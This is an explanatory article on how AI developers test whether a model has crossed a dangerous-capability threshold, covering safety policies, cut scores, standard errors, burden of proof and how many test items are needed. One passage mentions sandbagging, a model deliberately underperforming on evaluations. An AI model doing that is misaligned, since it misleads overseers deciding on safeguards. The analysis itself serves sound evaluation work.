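# Testing Whether an AI Model Has Crossed a Capability Threshold: Item Counts, Wrong Answer Keys and Saturated Tests

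## What a capability threshold test is asked to show

An AI developer runs a capability threshold test on a model to help decide whether the model can now do something dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards, such as coaching a novice through producing a known pathogen or breaking into well-defended software without human help. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for those safeguards. The trigger decision is the decision whether to treat a model as having crossed that threshold. It can affect when the company may release the model, who may use it, and in some cases whether development may continue.

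### The conditional promise

The policies behind these tests take the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y applies". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later described the policy's principle as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model exceeded a stated level of capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the research institute GovAI. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Most developers'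 safety policies now describe dangerous capability thresholds and compare them with test results, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks in legislation.

If-then commitments are appealing because a developer and its critics can disagree about when a danger will arrive and still agree on what should happen if a model turns out to be able to help make a weapon. But these commitments depend on someone finding out whether a model meets the condition, often when the model is only weeks old.

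OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability threshold, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, and if OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, the framework calls for a halt to further development.

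The promises changed in 2026 but kept their conditional form. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August. In November, according to Constantin's (2026) summary in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with safeguards required before each increase.

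### From words to a cut score

Developers first define a capability threshold in words. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, is that a model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic technical background, enabling them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021. Developers won't test this by giving novices a real pathogen, so they need a substitute test.

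The stand-in is a proxy test, a set of safer and cheaper tasks on which success should correlate with the dangerous ability. A table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists the proxies that OpenAI used for its model GPT-5. They included long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, virology troubleshooting with images, and problems about laboratory errors that people learn about from hands-on experience.

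The next step is to choose a cut score, the test score that stands for the capability threshold. For example, under version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations", each with an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may be close to a Critical Capability Level, the company's name for a capability threshold. The alert threshold is meant to be crossed early, so a model that crosses it has not necessarily reached the level. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks while the company still classed the level as unreached.

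People then make the trigger decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

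Information can be lost at every step from a threshold's wording to the decision about whether a model has crossed it. Words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "many" don't specify a number. A few thresholds do contain numbers. For example, OpenAI counts a model as Critical for AI self-improvement if, among other possibilities, it brings about a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. But that number describes the pace of research, and somebody would still have to decide what score on what test corresponds to it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, states that Anthropic cannot yet give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

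### Ruling out and ruling in

Ruling out a capability threshold means showing that the model is below it, and ruling it in means showing that the model is above it. These usually need different tests. For example, a pupil who fails long division is not ready for calculus, so a long-division test can rule calculus out, but a pupil who passes may or may not be ready. Passing a hard calculus paper shows that a pupil is ready, but failing it could have many causes, including that the paper was harder than it needed to be.

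Many early tests of dangerous capability checked for knowledge that anyone making a weapon would need. While models failed them, developers could argue that the risk was low. That argument no longer works in biology. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But these results don't make a strong case that the risk is high either, and the company calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

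Ruling out a capability has a further difficulty, which no choice of questions removes. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests give lower bounds on ability and cannot give upper bounds. They point to a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, whose first results greatly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do. In those results, the model exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

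Ruling out a capability therefore always assumes that the testers drew out roughly as much ability as a determined attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this assumption could in principle hold for human misuse, because testers only need to be better at using the model than the attackers are, but they do not think current testing meets that standard. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework provides for testing methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it.

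Which of the two a developer needs depends on where its policy puts the burden of proof. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 involved both. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra. That was enough for it to impose stricter security controls and pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

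OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had crossed the threshold until September 1, after gathering more evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for flaws that are already public. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, the possibility that test material had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a second set from 20 more recent flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI based its verdict on all of this evidence. The perfect score could hardly have been enough on its own, because the threshold concerns undiscovered flaws, which ExploitBench does not cover. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's release two days later with strengthened protections, the kind of response that crossing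 a threshold is meant to trigger.

### What the score itself can tell

Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model can troubleshoot failed virology experiments as well as a working specialist. Specialists write a 100-question test. The developer sets the cut score, the score it treats as showing specialist skill, at 80%.

Each question is an item, a single task that the developer scores separately. Each item has an answer key, the stored answer or automatic grader that determines whether a response counts as correct. The measured score is the share of the 100 items that the model gets right. If the specialists had written a different 100 items, just as good, the model would probably have scored a little higher or lower. The developer therefore wants to know the true score, the share that the model would get right over all the correctly keyed items of the kind the test samples.

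The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of such items would give. It comes from a short piece of arithmetic. Score each item 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the chance that the model gets a randomly drawn item right. The variance of one such result, which is the average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p). If the items are independent draws, the variance of the average over n of them is n times smaller. Taking the square root brings the result back to the scale of the score:

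SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At the cut score of the invented test, p is 0.8 and n is 100, so the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. In practice nobody knows p, so testers use the measured score instead.

A confidence interval turns this into a range. If testers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, a stated share of the intervals, usually 95%, would contain the underlying value. For a score that is not too close to 0 or 100%, on a test that is not too short, the 95% interval extends about two standard errors (1.96) to either side. A model that scores exactly 80% on the invented test therefore has an interval of about 8 points each way, from 72% to 88%. The developer's score is exactly at the threshold, and it is about as consistent with a model well below specialist skill as with one well above it.

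Resolution is the smallest difference in ability near the cut score that a test can detect at stated error rates. The error rates are part of the definition because a developer willing to be wrong one time in five can claim a finer resolution from the same test than one willing to be wrong one time in a hundred. The resolution is coarser than the 8 points read from the interval, since a model with a true score of 88% will score below 88% about four times in ten because of which items the specialists happened to write. Reliable detection takes a larger gap or a longer test.

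Three problems limit what these tests can show. Having few items causes random error, because the score depends partly on which items happen to be included. Label errors, which are items whose answer key is wrong, ambiguous or rejects valid answers, cause systematic error. They shift a capable model's score in the same direction every time, so adding more items of the same quality doesn't cancel them out. A ceiling makes the test less sensitive, because once a model answers nearly every item correctly, further ability barely changes its score. Item response curves describe this relation exactly. The standard error formula covers only the random error, so a long test with bad answer keys can produce a narrow interval around the wrong score.

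### Precision is not validity

Suppose the developer in the example could remove all three limits, so that it has unlimited items, every answer key is correct, and the test never becomes too easy. It learns that the model's true score is 83.0%, but it still does not know whether a model that answers written questions like a specialist would help anyone do dangerous work in a laboratory. That is a question of validity, meaning whether the proxy test matches the real danger, and it is separate from resolution.

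In biology, results on a proxy task have differed widely from results on the real one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. A developer that used written protocols as its proxy would have correctly measured a large effect on protocol writing, but it would not have measured whether the model helped people do the laboratory work. With only 153 participants, the trial could still have missed a modest effect.

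A proxy can also understate the danger. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but that attackers are not limited to the tasks in any set. Attackers may find a use for the model that the testers never thought to try.

Adding items narrows the interval around a score but does not make the test more valid. Improving validity usually means making the test more like the real task, using real laboratories or software, which takes time that developers may not have. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial for this purpose and found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

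## Deciding how fine the measurement must be

Before running a threshold test, a developer needs to set the cut score, the margin around it, the error rate it will accept in each direction, and the rule that turns a score into a verdict. If it leaves any of these until the results are in, it can choose the version that gives the answer it wants. From these decisions, a short calculation gives the standard error the test needs.

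### The choices to make first

In the virology example, the developer set the cut score at 80% because it took that to be specialist-level skill. The natural way to get such a number is to average specialists' scores on the test, but that average has its own error. Suppose the scores of 36 specialists have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from their average) of 12 points. The standard error of the average is then 12/√36, or 2 points. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so if the model's score also has a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the gap between the model and the specialists is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. With only nine specialists, the standard error of the cut score would be 4 points, twice that of the model's score.

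The margin is the distance from the cut score at which a wrong verdict is no longer acceptable. No affordable test can separate a model with a true score of 79.9% from one at 80.1%, but this hardly matters, since both are about equally dangerous. The developer has to decide how large a difference does matter, and its answer can differ above and below the cut score. A cautious developer will not want to clear a model that has reached the cut score, even narrowly, so it allows no margin above. Below a cut score of 80%, it might allow a margin of 5 points, accepting that a model at 78% will often get safeguards it did not quite need but wanting to clear a model at 75% most of the time.

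The developer next sets the error rates it will accept. A missed crossing means treating a model as below the threshold when it has reached it, and a false trigger means the reverse. False triggers cost money, delay releases and hinder legitimate researchers. A missed crossing can make help with a weapon publicly available, so most developers should tolerate fewer of them. Rates of 5% for missed crossings and 20% for false triggers are a reasonable starting point, but they come from statistical custom, and a developer should adjust them to its own estimate of the harm each error would do. OpenAI aims for tests with high recall (they catch most real crossings) and high precision (most triggers are real), but gives no figures for either.

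Finally, the rule has to cover cases such as several tests disagreeing or someone wanting to rerun a test. If a single test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model exactly at the cut score, letting the developer write new items and try again after each unfavorable result raises that chance to 14% over three attempts. Pooling the items from all attempts into one score avoids this problem.

### The required standard error

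The developer will clear the model if its measured score falls below a set line, which must be lower than the cut score to allow for chance. The gap depends on z, the number of standard errors beyond which a given share of results falls by chance. Counting results in one direction only, z is 1.645 for a 5% share and 0.84 for 20%.

A model exactly at the cut score should land below the line only 5% of the time, which gives:

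line = cut score − 1.645 × SE

A model one margin below the cut score should land above the line only 20% of the time, which gives:

line = cut score − margin + 0.84 × SE

Both equations describe the same line, so the right-hand sides are equal, and the cut score drops out:

required SE = margin / (z for missed crossings + z for false triggers)

With these error rates the divisor is about 2.49. A 5-point margin therefore needs a standard error of about 2 points, and a 10-point margin needs about 4. Stricter error rates demand a smaller standard error:

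| Missed crossings | False triggers | SE for a 5-point margin | SE for a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 20% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 5% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 5% | 1.3 | 2.5 |

If the developer also tolerates missed crossings up to 5 points above the cut score, it can use a margin of 10 points in the formula, 5 on each side of the cut score. The formula assumes that the standard error is the same at both ends of the margin, which is close enough for planning.

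The 100-item virology test has a standard error of 4 points at the cut score, so its resolution at these error rates is about 10 points. A developer that needed a 5-point margin could still limit missed crossings to 5% by drawing the line at about 73%, but the test would then trigger more than 60% of the time on a model with a true score of 75%. Halving the standard error to fix this would require four times as many items.

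### Three verdicts and the burden of proof

Comparing the cut score with an interval around the model's score is more informative than comparing it with the score alone, which only allows the verdicts "cleared" and "not cleared". If the whole interval is below the cut score, the verdict is "below". If the whole interval is above it, the verdict is "above". If the interval contains the cut score, the verdict is "undetermined". The interval should match the error rate. For example, a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side.

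On the 100-item test, a 90% interval extends about 6.6 points each way. A score of 73 or less therefore counts as below the threshold, and 87 or more counts as above it. The thirteen scores from 74 to 86 are inconclusive.

People often leave out the middle verdict when they report a result. The testers find that the score is not significantly above the cut score and write that the model "did not reach the threshold", which readers take to mean that the model is below it. But a model with a true score of 84%, well above the 80% threshold, would fail to reach 87 on this test about three times in four. A shorter test makes the mistake more likely. With 25 items, a model has to get 24 right before the interval is entirely above 80%, and a model with a true score of 90% would fall short of that 73% of the time.

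What the developer does with an undetermined result depends on who has to prove what:

| Verdict | If the developer must show the model is below | If someone must show the model is above |
|---|---|---|
| Below | Keep existing safeguards | Keep existing safeguards |
| Undetermined | Apply stronger safeguards | Keep existing safeguards |
| Above | Apply stronger safeguards | Apply stronger safeguards |

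Only the middle row changes, but that changes the developer's incentives. If someone must show that the model is above the threshold, a developer that wants to avoid new safeguards benefits from a short, noisy test. Such a test hurts the developer if it must show that the model is below the threshold. A model with a true score of 70% would then get a "below" verdict only about one time in three on the 25-item test, but nearly four times in five on the 100-item test, so the developer has a commercial reason to pay for more items.

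Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. In a footnote, the company expected a long period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, describes the same practice. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence, as it did when it first restricted Astra.

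OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives its Safety Advisory Group three options that closely resemble the three verdicts. The group can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower and more expensive evidence such as laboratory studies. But OpenAI also lets the group conclude that a model lacks the capability if its scores on automated tests stay below "indicative thresholds", performance levels that the company sets in advance. That inference is sound only if those levels are far enough below the real threshold to allow for error in the tests. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, the framework does not discuss the details of the tests, so an outsider can't check whether they are.

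### Turning a gap in ability into a gap in score

So far the margin has been in percentage points, but the developer cares about ability. One way to connect the two is to give the test to groups whose difference in skill people already understand. If working specialists average 80% and good graduate students average 68%, then 12 points correspond to the gap in skill between those students and specialists. The developer can then decide what fraction of that gap would be too large an error.

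It can't carry the answer over to another test, or even to another part of the same test, because the item response curve isn't a straight line. This curve gives the probability of a correct answer at each level of ability. In the simplest standard version, each equal step in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The curve is steep in the middle and flattens toward the top.

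Suppose all the items are equally hard. Raising a model's score from 50% to 55% multiplies its odds of a correct answer by 1.2. Going from 90% to 95% multiplies them by 2.1, and going from 94% to 99% multiplies them by 6.3. Each is a gain of 5 points, but the last takes about nine times as much added ability as the first, if ability is measured in log-odds.

The developer should therefore set the margin as a difference in ability and convert it to points at the cut score. Suppose the smallest difference worth detecting cuts a model's odds of answering correctly by a third. That is a drop of 10 points from a cut score of 50%, about 7 points from 80%, and only about 2 points from 95%. At the same error rates as before, the required standard errors are roughly 4, 3 and 0.9 points. Real tests mix easy and hard items, so developers have to estimate the curve relating ability to score from data,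 but the margin in points will almost always shrink as the cut score approaches 100%.

### Growth between tests

A verdict has to hold until the next test, and a model's scores can rise before then. The developer may continue training it, and users may find better scaffolding even if its weights never change. If scores rise by about 2 points a month and the next test is three months away, a model at 75% today will exceed the 80% cut score before it is tested again. The developer has to subtract the expected growth, here 6 points, from the cut score before allowing for measurement error. With a standard error of 2 points, the highest score at which a model can be cleared drops from about 77% to about 71%.

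Adding items reduces the allowance for measurement error but not the allowance for growth, which shrinks only if the developer tests more often or slows development. The developer should also project growth in ability first and then convert it to points, because a model that improves steadily will gain points quickly when its score is in the middle of the range and slowly when it is near the top.

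Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such allowances can be relied on. A developer usually watches for precursor abilities, milder skills that it expects to appear before the dangerous ones. If the gap between the two is shorter than expected, the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test. A single advance could also produce both at once, leaving no warning. A growth allowance based on past trends covers ordinary progress, but their argument is strongest against using it to cover sudden jumps.

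### Buffers in the developers' frameworks

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which expresses an improvement as the increase in training computation that would have produced it. The company dropped the number in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. It also moved from testing every three months to testing every six months, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, because the shorter cycle had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

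Version 2.2 kept those intervals and accounted for growth qualitatively. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques for enhancing it. The company also informally forecast how scores would change before the next full assessment, and left headroom in case somebody stole the model or customised it in the following months. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. This was a sensible response to a thin margin, but the policy did not specify what margin counted as too thin.

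The 2026 versions rely on argument rather than a numerical buffer. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model, and explains whether it believes it has crossed each threshold. For automated AI research, Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that call for milder safeguards.

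Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to cover the period until the next full assessment, according to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1. This is the growth allowance described above, though without a figure. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. It may also update the threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. Sometimes this will be a fair correction of a threshold that was too cautious. But it also lets the company move the threshold after seeing the score, and an outsider would need to see the evidence to tell whether the change was justified.

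The same version added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical ones and call for proportionate safeguards. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, machine learning research, and misalignment. A graduated response makes errors less serious, because a model near a boundary gets somewhat too much or too little protection rather than all or none. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new levels an improvement, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

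OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety margins" without saying how large they should be. Its clearest early-warning provision is that the company starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. The framework rewrite that OpenAI announced in August may change these provisions.

### What drug trials and licensing exams do

Showing that a model is below a threshold is much like running a non-inferiority trial in medicine, where researchers try to show that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. Before the trial begins, they write into the protocol a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept, and justify it from earlier trials of the existing drug. They succeed only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. If the interval crosses the margin, they have not shown non-inferiority,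 however good the average looks. The company that wants to sell the drug has to prove its case and pay for a trial large enough to do so.

Non-inferiority trials are also unreliable when many patients skip their pills, because both drugs then look alike and a poor drug can pass. Testers who elicit too little of a model's ability create the same kind of error, and a narrow interval does not protect against it.

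A licensing exam can be very reliable on average because it easily separates excellent candidates from very weak ones, and still be poor at judging those near the cut score. Professional testing standards in the United States therefore call for exam providers to report the standard error near each cut score and to estimate how many candidates would get the same verdict if they took the test again. AI developers could report the standard error at the cut score with very little work. Consistency of verdicts is harder for them to estimate, since an exam board may have thousands of candidates and a developer usually has one model and others related to it.

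### Whether thresholds written in words can bear such precision

A critic could fairly call it false precision to argue about a standard error of 2 points when nobody knows whether "meaningful counterfactual assistance" begins at 75% or 85% on a virology test. The thresholds also change. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In May it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The April wording covered significant help toward catastrophes far beyond COVID-19, while the new wording concerns whether a model can stand in for scarce human experts. A test built for the old wording might not fit the new one.

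Anthropic made a related argument in 2024, when it stopped committing to tests specified in advance. It wrote that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

These are good reasons not to treat a cut score as a fact about danger, but weaker reasons for skipping the calculation. The developer still has to decide whether to apply the safeguards, and that decision sets a threshold even if nobody writes it down. The developer can also set the error rates, the burden of proof and the margin in ability before testing, while remaining free to replace the items. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of flexibility, which is that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

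The calculation can also account for a vaguely worded threshold. If experts place the threshold anywhere between 75% and 85%, the developer can conclude that the model falls short of it only when the whole interval lies below 75%, and that the model has crossed it only when the whole interval lies above 85%. On the 100-item test, the undetermined range then grows from thirteen possible scores to twenty-three, from 68 to 90. More items would narrow that range, but never to less than the 10 percentage points on which the experts disagree.

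## How many items a test needs

Once a developer knows the standard error it needs, it can work out how many items to commission. Solving the standard error formula for n gives:

n = p(1 − p) / SE²

The 5-point margin in the virology example requires a standard error of about 2 points. At the 80% cut score, that takes 0.16 / 0.02² = 400 items, four times as many as the specialists wrote.

A slightly more accurate version uses a separate standard error at each end of the margin. Let c be the cut score and b the lower true score that the developer wants to tell apart from it. At error rates of 5% for missed crossings and 20% for false triggers:

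√n = ( 1.645 × √(c(1 − c)) + 0.84 × √(b(1 − b)) ) / (c − b)

For a true score of 75%, the right-hand side is (1.645 × 0.400 + 0.84 × 0.433) / 0.05, or about 20.4, so the test needs about 420 items. For a true score of 70%, it is about 10.4, so about 110 items are enough.

The table below uses the same arithmetic to show how precise a test of a given length is. The middle column gives the usual 95% interval, and the last column gives the resolution at the same error rates as before.

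| Items | 95% interval around a score of 80% | Smallest gap below the cut score that the test can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% to 105% | 34 points |
| 50 | 69% to 91% | 15 points |
| 100 | 72% to 88% | 10 points |
| 200 | 74% to 86% | 7 points |
| 500 | 76% to 84% | 5 points |

(No model can score 105%. The usual formula breaks down on tests this short, and the 10-item row is only a rough guide.)

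The number of items needed grows with the square of the precision, so a 2-point margin needs about 2,500 items and a 1-point margin about 10,000. Stricter error rates have a smaller effect. Allowing only 1% missed crossings and 5% false triggers raises the 420 items to about 1,080. If the developer sets its margin in terms of ability, the number also depends on the cut score. Detecting a model whose odds of a correct answer are a third lower than at the cut score takes about 150 items when the cut score is 50%, 200 when it is 80% and 620 when it is 95%.

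Statisticians call this kind of planning a power analysis. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing one before commissioning a test and basing it on the smallest difference that would change the decision, not the difference the testers hope to report. It cites a 2020 analysis by Card and colleagues, which found that many of the test sets in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests, were too small to detect the improvements researchers were reporting on them.

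### Variation between items and within them

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the standard starting point for these calculations in AI testing. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a test's items as random draws from an unseen, infinite population of similar items and defines the model's true score as its average over that population.

Under this assumption, a score varies for two reasons. Items differ in difficulty, so another set of items would give another score. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model may get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If the model attempts each of n items K times and the testers average the results:

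variance of the score = ( variance between items + variance within items / K ) / n

Only the second term in the brackets is divided by K, so repeated attempts reduce the noise within items but not the noise between them. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items. Making two attempts per item instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and making four cuts it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

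On the virology test, the total variance per item at the cut score is 0.16. Suppose that 0.10 of this comes from differences between items and 0.06 from differences between attempts at the same item. With 100 items, the standard error is 4.0 points for one attempt per item, 3.3 points for ten attempts, and 3.2 points for an unlimited number. To reduce the standard error to 2 points, the developer would still need at least 250 items, however many times the model attempted each one.

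Ten attempts at the same item are not independent, because they share whatever makes that item easy or hard. A common mistake is to count 100 items with ten attempts each as 1,000 independent results, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points, less than half the correct figure.

Some testers try to remove the noise within items by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behavior and can turn noise within items into noise between them, which repeated attempts can't reduce. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, most of the noise lay between items at a low temperature and within them at a high temperature, but the total was similar.

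### Whether the items are the whole test

Some testers object to treating test items as a sample from a larger population. Specialists wrote the 100 virology questions and did not draw them at random from a larger set. On this view, the model's score on those questions has no sampling error apart from the randomness of its own answers.

This is right for some purposes. Wang's examples are a driving theory test whose questions are public, and a list of important unsolved problems, where people care about those particular items. A capability threshold could take this form if it named a fixed list of tasks. In *New Report* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, calls performance on the items in the test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar items "generalized accuracy". They need different formulas, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark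 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

With ten attempts per item and the variances assumed above, the virology test has a standard error of 0.8 points if only these 100 items matter, and 3.3 points if they are a sample of a larger set of possible items. A trigger decision nearly always needs the larger figure, because the threshold covers more than the items on the test. OpenAI's biology threshold, for instance, concerns help with creating biological threats in general.

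A better version of the objection is that the formula assumes random sampling, which test writers rarely use. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, which are published tests for comparing models. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling to choose their items, and 27.0% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or taking whatever data was at hand.

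The calculated standard error covers only the random variation in which items the same writers might have produced on another occasion. If those writers favor topics that textbooks cover well, every set they write will overstate the model's ability in the same way, and the interval will not reflect that bias. The true uncertainty is then usually larger than the formula gives, so this version of the objection does not justify reporting a narrower interval. A developer can partly address the objection by listing the topics and skills the threshold covers before anyone writes an item, and then sampling from the list.

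### Items that share a source

Specialists often write several questions about one scenario, such as five about the same failed cell culture. A model that misreads the scenario may get all five wrong, so the items are not independent and the usual standard error is too small.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists have long used. It adds a term for every pair of items that come from the same source:

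clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the model's scores on two items from one source, s̄ is its average score, and the sum includes each pair in both orders. If the model tends to get both items right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If it always gets the same score on every item from a source, each source counts as a single item.

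The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and Miller found that an Anthropic model's clustered standard error on it was three times the usual one. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which gives each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.1 on a third test, RACE-H.

For planning, survey statisticians use a shortcut called the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

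design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items per source, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is roughly the share of the variance that lies between sources. Suppose the 100 virology items come from 20 scenarios with five questions each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, so the 100 items give about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 4 points to 5.9. The developer would need about 920 items of this kind to match the precision of 420 independent ones.

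*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested such predictions against real results. In one experiment, a small mathematics model answered sets of 100 school problems from GSM-Symbolic, a published test with many variants of each problem template. The standard deviation of scores across sets was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. The usual 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true value only 51% of the time. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so extra variants added very little precision. Going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by about 2%.

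On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was much weaker, at about 0.03 for a typical system. But 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. A developer can't guess where its own test falls between these two cases, so it has to estimate the correlation from data.

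The clustered standard error can be unreliable when a test has few sources, because it estimates the variation between sources from those sources alone. Qiu tried a related method, resampling whole sources, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. Estimating ρ from separate data and widening the usual interval by the square root of the design effect worked better, with 93% to 98% coverage on the concentrated sets. For SWE-bench, Qiu estimated ρ from the published results of ten other systems, and three were nearly enough. A developer that has run earlier models on its test already has data for estimating ρ, though Qiu cautions that ρ depends on the model as well as the test.

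The correction failed on scores that count an item as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Testers sometimes use these scores in threshold tests because attackers can usually retry. With 16 attempts per problem and ten templates, the widened intervals covered the true value only 76% of the time.

### Comparing a model with a reference model

A developer can compare the new model with a reference model whose position relative to the threshold it already knows, such as an earlier one that experts tested at length. It runs both models on the same items and studies the difference between their scores. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two models have taken the same test. If the items happen to be easy, both scores rise, and the difference stays about the same.

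Whether this beats a fixed cut score depends on how often the two models disagree. Suppose each model attempts each item once. Let u be the share of items that only the new model gets right, and v the share that only the reference model gets right. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference, which is u − v. Its standard error is:

SE of the difference = √( (u + v − (u − v)²) / n )

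Now suppose the reference model sits exactly at the threshold with a true score of 80%, and the developer wants to tell it apart from a new model at 75%, at the same 5% and 20% error rates. With a fixed cut score this took about 420 items. With the reference model it takes:

| Share of items on which the models disagree | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 250 |
| 15% | 370 |
| 17% | 420 |
| 25% | 620 |
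| 35% (the models' results are unrelated) | 860 |

The reference model is the better baseline if it and the tested model disagree on fewer than about 17% of the items, which corresponds to a correlation of about one half between their results. If they disagree more often, the reference model adds more noise than it cancels.

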